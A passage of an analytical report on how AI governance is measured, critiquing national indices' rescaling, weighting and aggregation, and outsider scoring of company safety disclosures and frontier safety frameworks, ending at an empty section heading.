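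**Missing values.** Some indicators come from an opinion survey that covered 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 countries in the index have no survey data. When a figure is missing, Zeng and colleagues take the country's figure from the previous year and adjust it by the average growth across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, they use the country's scores on related indicators. For a country with no data at all on public acceptance of AI, they would use its score for the whole pillar, so its "acceptance" figure would depend on things like how many elderly people use the internet and how many papers its researchers publish. This is a reasonable way to keep a country in the table, but the resulting figure is not evidence of what its public thinks.

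**Rescaling.** Nobody can add patents to percentages, so index makers convert everything to a common scale, often from 0 to 100. The basic formula of Zeng and colleagues is

$$\text{score} = 50 + 25 \times \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the country's value, $\mu$ is the average of all the countries and $\sigma$ is a measure of how widely they are spread. They cut off anything below 0 or above 100.

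Suppose that the indicator is the share of adults who can recognise AI-generated disinformation, that the average is 40 per cent and that the spread is 10 points. A country at 50 per cent scores 75. If every country then improves by 10 points, the average rises to 50 per cent and this country reaches 60 per cent, but it still scores 75. No other country's score changes either, and the same would be true if every country got worse by the same amount. A scale of this kind can be used to compare countries, but not to find out whether governments as a group are keeping a promise.

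One of Zeng and colleagues' yes-or-no indicators gives a country 100 points if it has published a national AI strategy and 0 if it has not. All 40 countries now have one, so the indicator no longer distinguishes between them. Their question about whether the strategy contains an implementation plan is better. To earn the points, a strategy needs verifiable targets or specific measures, because vague ones make it hard to assess whether a country has achieved its objectives. But a country gets the full 100 for having the plan, whether or not it carries the plan out.

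**Weighting.** Zeng and colleagues take simple averages at each level: indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, pillars into the total. Equal weights sound like a refusal to take sides. In practice the weight of an indicator depends on how many others share its group. Each pillar is worth a quarter of the total. The "environment" pillar has only two dimensions, and one of those has a single indicator, the number of reported AI incidents, which therefore accounts for an eighth of a country's entire score. The "instruments" pillar has seven dimensions, so each indicator in it counts for much less. Working through the structure gives these nominal weights:

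| AGILE indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Reported AI incidents (more incidents lower the score) | 12.5% |
| Data centres | 2.8% |
| A comprehensive national AI law | 1.2% |
| Gender ratio of active AI researchers | 1.0% |
| A published national AI strategy | 0.9% |

The index gives a country's data centres more than twice the weight of its AI law, though hardly anyone would think they should count for that much in a measure of governance. Probably nobody chose this weighting deliberately. It is a side effect of how the index's makers arranged the groups of indicators.

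**Aggregation.** The final step decides whether a country can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Imagine an index whose five components are research, infrastructure, skills, international co-operation and the safety of AI systems. Country A scores 90, 90, 80 and 85 on the first four and 15 on safety. Country B scores 60 on everything. With an ordinary average, A wins comfortably:

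$$\frac{90+90+80+85+15}{5} = 72 \quad\text{against}\quad 60$$

A would win even with a safety score of zero, since its average would still be 69.

The usual alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root:

$$\sqrt[5]{90\times 90\times 80\times 85\times 15} \approx 60.7$$

B still has 60, so A's lead has shrunk from 12 points to less than one. If A's safety score were 14 instead of 15, its total would drop to 59.9, below B's. If its safety score were zero, its total would also be zero. Both calculations use the same data, but the choice of formula determines how much a country can gain from ignoring safety.

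With the geometric mean, an error in one very low score can badly distort a country's total, and country A can still come out ahead with a safety score of 15. If the makers of an index believe that high scores elsewhere should not make up for a low score on certain measures, they can express this more directly by setting a minimum requirement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent research organisation that rates countries on AI and democratic values, has a similar rule. A country that excludes civil society from policymaking cannot reach its top tier, however well it does otherwise.

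Averages also hide conflicts between goals. Recent research that Stanford HAI reviewed found that improving privacy can reduce fairness and improving safety can reduce accuracy. If a country's AI systems became more private but less fair, its average might not change, even though the people using those systems would notice both changes.

Index makers can check how much their choices matter by recalculating the scores with other weights and formulas. According to NRAT, the OECD did robustness and sensitivity checks of its results for 2023 and 2024, and found large differences between countries and between components. Such checks can show that a country's position does not depend on one arbitrary weight, but they can't show that the index is valid, because the results could be robust even if all 28 indicators measured the wrong thing.

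The components differ widely, which is a good reason to read them rather than the total. The OECD publishes a profile of each country alongside the scores, and a government that wants to improve will learn more from its profile than from any average.

### What the AGILE Index counts as effectiveness

The AGILE Index has a whole pillar called "AI Governance Effectiveness", which sounds like exactly what the OECD's index lacks. It has 17 indicators in five dimensions:

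- public understanding of AI, measured partly by pupils' scores in mathematics, the number of people taking courses on the Coursera website and Google searches about AI;
- social acceptance, which covers whether people trust AI and expect good things from it, and whether companies are willing to adopt it;
- inclusivity, including the gender ratio of AI researchers and the share of young women who can program;
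- openness, measured by popular models and datasets that developers have released and by contributions to open-source projects;
- research activity, measured by the number and share of publications on AI governance, AI safety and sustainable development.

None of these indicators measures how often AI systems fail, whom they harm or whether they treat people fairly. The count of safety papers is the closest in subject, but it measures only research output.

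Zeng and colleagues could answer that safety isn't the only commitment. They tie each dimension to an article of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which asks governments to teach the public about AI and to encourage women to take part in developing it. Measured against that promise, the gender ratio of researchers is a legitimate outcome indicator, and it has improved. In the publications that Zeng and colleagues analysed, there were 4 male authors for every female author in 2017 and 2.2 in 2025. (They inferred gender from names, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

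AI governance may not have contributed to these results. More women may have entered the field because universities recruited them or because salaries rose. Pupils' mathematics scores reflect years of schooling, most of it before their governments had any AI policy.

Public trust is the most doubtful of these measures. People may trust AI because it is trustworthy, or because they have not heard about its failures. A government that investigated faulty systems and published the results might well lower trust in the short run, and its measured effectiveness would fall.

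The index's own results suggest that something is wrong with the label. Zeng and colleagues report these average scores for richer and poorer countries:

| Pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

High-income countries score far higher than middle-income countries on governance instruments, which include laws and standards, but slightly lower on "effectiveness". Zeng and colleagues explain this by saying that people in middle-income countries are more accepting of AI. Their explanation is more likely than the alternative, that governance instruments achieve nothing or do harm. If they are right, the effectiveness pillar largely measures opinion and provides very little evidence about whether laws and standards work.

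The index's total score also conflicts with its guiding principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". The total adds development to governance, so a country with a huge AI industry and weak rules earns points for the industry, when by the principle it should lose them. Zeng and colleagues do better when they compare the pillars instead of using the total. They describe Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "Governance Shortfallers", whose AI research and use are ahead of their policies, a specific claim that each government could check.

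China overtook the United States at the top of the 2025 ranking. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the more lenient American approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. But their report is a pre-release version, and its appendix still lists the United States as an example of a country that earns full marks for a comprehensive AI law, so it is hard to tell how many points the United States lost because of the repeal. The change in rank came from a change in official documents and is not evidence that American AI systems had become less safe.

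Researchers at Chinese research institutes built the index with money from a national science programme and the city of Beijing. These ties are a reason for someone else to redo the scoring, but they don't show that the researchers favoured China. The method is published, so outsiders can look for signs of bias.

### Indices that look for practice

Three other indices deal with governance, and they differ in how far they look beyond documents.

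The Global Index on Responsible AI goes furthest in measuring implementation. According to its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the second edition documents policy commitments, evidence that governments are implementing them, the work of civil society organisations, and the wider conditions that make responsible AI possible. The accompanying report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), says that researchers assess whether a government framework exists, how good it is, and whether the government has acted on it. A country with a good law on automated welfare decisions but no evidence of enforcement should therefore score lower than one that enforces the same law, a difference that a count of strategies would miss.

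The index also records abuse of AI by governments, which is closer to an outcome than anything in the OECD's components because abuse such as unlawful surveillance directly harms people. Its makers admit, however, that their method may not reflect how serious or widespread the abuse is, and that "a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well" on the other dimensions. This is the same problem as Country A's, but with people's rights instead of safety. The rest of the evidence about practice concerns what governments did, so it can show that they implemented a policy but not that the policy worked.

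CAIDP's index focuses more on commitments. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) presents the latest edition, which sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics. The first edition covered 30 countries, and CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covered 80. One metric is whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles, and the next is whether it has implemented them. Two similar metrics cover the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. CAIDP is right to separate promises from implementation, but it scores both from legal texts, primary documents and official actions, so "implemented" can only mean that the government took some official action.

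South Korea's comprehensive AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems and transparency about AI-generated content. Japan's 2025 law is much lighter, with no strong sanctions. Yet in the 2026 index Japan stayed in the top tier and South Korea fell out of it for the first time. Herald Business identified Japan's signature of the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a significant factor in its standing, and interpreted South Korea's fall as a signal that countries must move from declarations to implementation. The rankings fit that interpretation poorly, because South Korea fell despite having a binding law, while signing a treaty helped Japan stay in the top tier.

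Some arguments support CAIDP's approach. The Council of Europe treaty is legally binding, and a signature is a commitment to people outside the country as well as inside it. Signing doesn't guarantee a high tier either, since the United States signed in 2024 and is now in the third. CAIDP also considers some enforcement. Rotenberg credits Canada because its privacy commissioner has investigated AI companies, including Clearview AI and OpenAI. But Canada is in the top tier even though its proposed AI law failed in Parliament. CAIDP also campaigned for the treaty before it began grading countries on endorsing it, so that metric measures how far governments took its advice.

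The index published by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, assesses how well governments are positioned to adopt and govern AI, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. A government can be ready in this sense for years without doing anything. In the 2025 edition, South Korea scored 96 on policy capability, higher than the United States, which ranked first overall. South Korea ranked eighth, five places lower than the year before, Asia Business Daily reported. The index also covers infrastructure and adoption, so a near-perfect policy score doesn't guarantee a high rank.

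CADE concludes from the Oxford index that governance matters more than technology alone, because countries with high scores tend to have clear strategies and accountability structures. This reasoning is partly circular because policy is part of the score, so countries with better policies will tend to score higher whether or not those policies do any good.

The indices disagree sharply about the same countries. The 2025 AGILE Index ranked China first and the United States second, while in 2026 CAIDP put China in the fourth of its five tiers and the United States in the third. Both results could be right, since China has many AI rules and a very large AI industry, and CAIDP assesses whether a country's policies fit democratic values. But a politician can call either index a measure of "AI governance" and cite whichever gives the better result.

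Agreement between indices may be weaker evidence than it seems. Erkkilä, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, analysed the data sources of global indices on competitiveness, innovation, human capital and AI, and found that they increasingly share data and concepts. The AGILE Index, for example, takes its figures on private investment from Stanford and much of its "environment" pillar from existing World Bank and United Nations indices. If two indices rely on the same investment figures, both will place a rich country high, and the second adds little confirmation to the first. Erkkilä also argues that these indices steer AI policy towards economic competitiveness, which the older rankings already measured.

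### Do high scores predict good results?

An index of preparation would be useful, even without outcome indicators, if countries with high scores later had better results. Public health provides a rare test of this. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and the United States, which had the highest score, recorded more than a million deaths.

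Early studies cast doubt on the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of pandemic outcomes. Abbey and colleagues (2020, *PLOS ONE*) found that it did not predict how well OECD countries responded to the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020, *Journal of Infection*) found that countries with higher scores had recorded a greater burden of COVID-19.

These comparisons were weak because countries with high scores tend to have older populations, for whom COVID-19 was far more dangerous, and tend to count deaths better. The distortion can be large. In an invented example, a well-prepared country with an old population records all its deaths, 200 per 100,000 people, when an average response would have led to 400 given its age structure. A badly prepared country with a young population records 50 deaths per 100,000 but actually has 150, when an average response would have led to 100.

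| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths expected from age structure | 400 | 100 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 0.5 | 1.5 |

By recorded deaths, the prepared country did four times worse. Relative to what its population faced, it did three times better.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, made corrections of this kind with real data. They replaced recorded deaths with estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) and adjusted for age and national income. After these changes, countries with higher scores on the index had lower mortality. Preparation therefore seems to have helped, but I don't think people who rely on the index should consider the question settled.

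The relationship did not appear when Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several of the researchers had also helped build the index.

The dispute was entirely about how to measure the outcome, since the countries' scores were the same throughout. Measuring outcomes will be harder for anyone testing an AI index than it was for epidemiologists, who had death registers and a clear definition of death. A country where people use AI more and journalists report on it more will have more recorded AI incidents, just as countries with good registers had more recorded deaths. A naive comparison could therefore make good governance look harmful, and correcting it would take figures on use and under-reporting for each country.

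Unlike hospitals, AI systems also operate across borders. People in Norway and Peru may use the same American chatbot, with the same faults. Norway's place in CAIDP's top tier has little bearing on how the chatbot's developer trained it. A national score should be most predictive for systems that the government buys, runs or licenses, such as software that decides on welfare claims. Researchers could compare error rates in those systems between countries with high and low scores, if governments let them see the records.

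## Company disclosures and the outsiders who score them

Companies build and run most of the advanced AI systems in use, so they hold most of the evidence about whether they keep their promises. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. Some of this is in answers to a standard questionnaire that the G7 asked for, and the rest is in policies, blog posts and the technical reports that accompany new models. Several research groups read these documents and score each company.

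### Reports to the G7

The G7 governments had promised monitoring tools to go with their 2023 code of conduct, and they asked the OECD to develop them. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, and launched the finished version in February 2025. The voluntary questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions on subjects from risk assessment and security to labels for AI-generated content. Most are open questions that organisations can answer at any length.

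By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed all of them in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They also interviewed people who had helped design the questionnaire or might use the reports, and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses are opinions from an unrepresentative sample. The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one of the ten authors had moved to Amazon by the time it came out.

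Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Their length ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. Some answered as developers of AI and others as users of someone else's systems. These differences partly reflect who took part, since the 24 organisations included leading AI developers, telephone companies and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The open format let such different organisations answer the same questions, but a hospital that wants to know which of two developers tests its models more thoroughly will often not find the answer in their reports.

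It was also unclear whom the reports were for. Bogen and colleagues wanted a better "theory of change", an account of how publishing reports is supposed to lead to safer AI. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop it had submitted a report.

Verification is the biggest problem. Most organisations did not clearly separate the practices they had introduced from those they were planning or trying out. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show whether it worked. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking exactly what it did. Some of the largest developers, which have the most to report, mainly linked to their own policies and technical documents. If a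 company later changes those pages, readers cannot tell from the report what it said at the time.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of its answers. They may remove an organisation from the public list if its report turns out to be inaccurate, but someone else would have to find the inaccuracies.

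The OECD nevertheless drew a favourable conclusion from the first 20 reports. Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed what the organisations said about their practices, and the OECD (2025) said when announcing the analysis that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The OECD based this conclusion about AI systems on organisations' accounts of what they do, as it did with its 2024 verdict on governments' progress towards safe AI.

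### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched the second version of its reporting form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it at an event on 2 June. It has 31 questions, many with boxes to tick. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems, and the form labels each question with the roles it suits. New questions cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

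These changes make company disclosures easier to compare. A researcher can now count how many model developers say that independent outsiders red-team their systems, which in 2025 would have meant interpreting pages of prose. But a company with 50 full-time testers and one that spent an afternoon testing can both tick "internal red teaming", and only the written answers that follow some of the questions could show the difference.

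The form's questions are still almost entirely about practices. Most have a space for "Tools used / Metrics used", where a company can name what it measures without giving the values. The developer of a medicine assistant could write that it tracks dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations and leave out whether the figure is 7 or 700. One question is whether the company's public documents include a summary of its test results, with a request for a link. The clearest request for a number is optional and concerns an input, the staff time and money an organisation spends on compliance.

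Two of the questions could still be useful for measuring outcomes. One is how the organisation decides when a severe risk is "unreasonable", a word the OECD's safety principle does not define. If many developers answered precisely, their answers would supply the standard that governments never set. The other is whether the company publishes statistics on how people use its systems. These statistics are meant for studying AI's economic effects, but they could also measure exposure.

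Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies give more figures, separate what they do from what they plan, and say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. Version 2.0 partly separates current practice from plans, for instance by offering "not currently implemented" as an answer on controls for AI agents. It has no question about whether anyone has audited the report.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to complete the new form. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list showed 35 reports from that autumn, compared with 25 from the whole first round. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported again. Amazon and Mistral, a French AI developer, had pledged to report, but the list had no 2026 report from either. The newcomers included the Paris transport operator RATP and several other French organisations, and a Korean preparatory school had reported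 for the second time. The growth shows that the new form is easier to complete, but the additional reports add little to what anyone knows about the most capable models, because only a few companies build those.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 had no reporting system. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents whether companies had kept them. The study covered all 16 signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

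They first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company red-teams its models internally, whether it uses outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. They then collected policies, technical reports, blog posts and other documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024, using an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

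Two of the researchers independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a 1 or a 0 and citing a source for each of the 480 judgements. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the other 117 to reach a decision. This agreement is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They published the reasons for every score, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation.

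Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13, five months after it signed. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI and Anthropic are only one indicator apart. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the order at the top is unreliable, but such disagreement could hardly explain the gap between OpenAI and Apple.

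| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for the security of model weights, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23 per cent. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which scores zero in the paper's introduction but meets all three indicators in the results table. That one company moves the average by six points, but security is the weakest area either way.

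The highest score in the table, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84 per cent. Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies satisfied the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

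### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights carefully and say nothing about it, since a detailed description might help a thief.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some indicators than on others. A company can run a programme for catching disloyal employees in secret, so its silence is weak evidence that it has none. But a reward for reporting faults works only if people have heard of it, so most of the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably had no clear scheme that covered their AI systems. Salesforce cited its reward programme for security faults as proof that it had kept the commitment, but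 Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the programme's description didn't say that AI systems were included.

The need for secrecy does not fully justify withholding information, even about security. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can publish something about these practices. Those that haven't could probably do so without revealing much.

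Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. Nobody can say what counts as enough to "protect children".
- They should be targeted at companies with a particular role. A promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that develops hardly any models.
- They should allow the public to verify them. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

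Scoring documents cannot show whether the promises changed any company's conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, but the first group may already have worked this way before signing. Measuring the effect of the promises needs a different kind of study, and the last part of that report would fill this gap.

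### Transparency over time

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published every year since 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

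The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The big developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The fall in the average score since 2024 is partly due to changes in the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages come from different tests of different groups. Most of the companies they scored in both years also did worse, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14, but the new indicators could explain some of that too. Stronger evidence of a real decline comes from cases where a company stopped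 publishing information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of method can't explain.

This index measures how much companies disclose, so it comes close to an outcome indicator for transparency, one of the "trustworthy AI" values that governments and companies promised. It is a much weaker indicator of safety. IBM had scored zero for red-teaming in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a company can be open about its training data without having published evidence that it tests its models for danger.

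The index also shows that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Figures on exposure are therefore among the hardest to find.

### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. This is among the easiest AI promises to check, because anyone can look for the framework on a company's website. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that month that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. Nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had still not published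 a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored the content of twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

To address the objection that a young industry should not have to meet the standards of nuclear power, SaferAI calculated what it calls the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The peer ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median. This means that much of the shortfall consists of things that a competitor has already put in writing.

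The frameworks are weakest on the points where a commitment would need to be firm. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

SaferAI scored what the frameworks promise, and it warns that a company's practice may differ. A developer that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would outscore a careful developer with a short one. The Seoul trackers show whether companies published a framework, and SaferAI's scores show how much the frameworks commit them to, but neither shows whether companies follow them.

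### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these assessments is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, for 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five answered.

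Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a grade from A+ to F in the areas they knew about. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged them. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

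| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI lost its C+ over a difference of 0.03, in an edition with two new indicators and a new panel member. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

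The drop in xAI's score is large enough to be real, but it is hard to tell what caused it. For the first time since the index began, the company did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information. They also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. A low score can therefore reflect missing information, harm or both, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

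Some indicators measure agreement with particular views more than safety. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. None of the main commitments includes such a ban. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

The "current harms" area goes further than the other assessments of companies, because the institute intends it to cover demonstrated results instead of promises. It includes scores on safety tests, reported incidents and military use. One of the experts called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the problem. It makes up only a sixth of the total score, the same as information sharing.

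### Companies that rewrote their promises

Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute reports in its July index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but under the third version of its policy, it would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

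The companies have a case. If a careful developer stops work alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The companies also wrote their first frameworks when nobody had much experience with them, and may have chosen some thresholds badly. SaferAI accepts that keeping some discretion may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain.

But if four developers each adopt a condition of this kind, under which they may relax their rules when another does, the first to relax its rules allows the other three to follow. SaferAI also found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that many revisions came without a record of what had changed and why. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision fixed a problem with a commitment or weakened it.

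Rewriting also makes implementation harder to measure, because a company that edits its framework whenever it becomes inconvenient will always comply with the current version. Outsiders can deal with this by keeping old versions and checking conduct against the original promise. The Seoul text also helps because companies cannot edit it on their own. Its pledge to hold back a model that is too risky makes no exception for what competitors do, so a company that released such a model because a rival had done the same might be following its own framework while breaking the pledge it made in Seoul.

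An overall score can easily hide a company's retreat from a pledge. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points, partly because its new framework describes risks in more detail, in the same edition in which the experts found that it had backed away from its pledge.

### Legal duties to have a framework

Some of these voluntary documents now have legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life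 Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws that are in force or about to be. Some of the new rules also require companies to report incidents, and these reports are a separate source of evidence.

Laws like these solve the simplest problem the Seoul trackers found, which was that companies signed a pledge and published nothing. Large developers in California can no longer do this. According to the institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

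The laws do less to control what the frameworks contain. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so that no court could enforce them. SaferAI notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The fullest frameworks and the weakened pledges to pause appeared in the same period. This doesn't prove that the law caused the weakening, since competition is an obvious alternative explanation. But regulators should expect the incentive to weaken promises to grow as enforcement becomes more likely. The European code protects better against this because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

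### Do the scores reward good paperwork?

Critics can argue that these scores measure how well a company writes about safety, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and they acknowledge that effort strongly influences the results. A big company can afford a team to write such reports, while a small one with equally good practices may not bother. In the July safety index, even companies with no framework received some credit for signing safety commitments.

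The clearest example is whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' policies and, separately, how the companies had treated whistleblowers. Its experts found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, so scoring the policies alone would have been misleading. Meta's policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

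Defenders of scoring reply that nobody can check a practice that a company keeps secret, so disclosure has to come first. The same example supports them, since the experts could see that Meta's conduct was inconsistent with its policy only because they had the policy. Wang and colleagues could reject Salesforce's claim about its reward programme because Salesforce had described the programme publicly. When a company makes a specific public statement, employees, journalists and regulators can contradict it.

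Both sides are right. A low score is a bad sign when the company could have published the missing information without harming itself, as with a reward scheme or a list of a model's limitations. A high score is weaker evidence of good conduct, particularly when the scorers gave credit for general statements. It becomes stronger the more of the company's claims an outsider could disprove if they were false. The name of an outside tester, the dates of the tests and the number of faults found are therefore far more useful than a statement such as "We take red-teaming seriously", which gives an outsider almost nothing to check.

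Even specific claims may be untrue, and reading more disclosures will not reveal it. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Someone has to inspect a company's internal records to find out whether it ran the tests it describes.

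## Audits of whether required steps were taken

A compliance audit checks whether each organisation with a particular duty, such as publishing a list of AI systems by a certain date, has fulfilled it. Because the audit starts from the duty and not from what an organisation chose to report, it can reveal what is missing, which self-reported policy inventories rarely do. It works best when the duty is legally binding and has a deadline. Most AI examples so far are American.

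### US federal agencies

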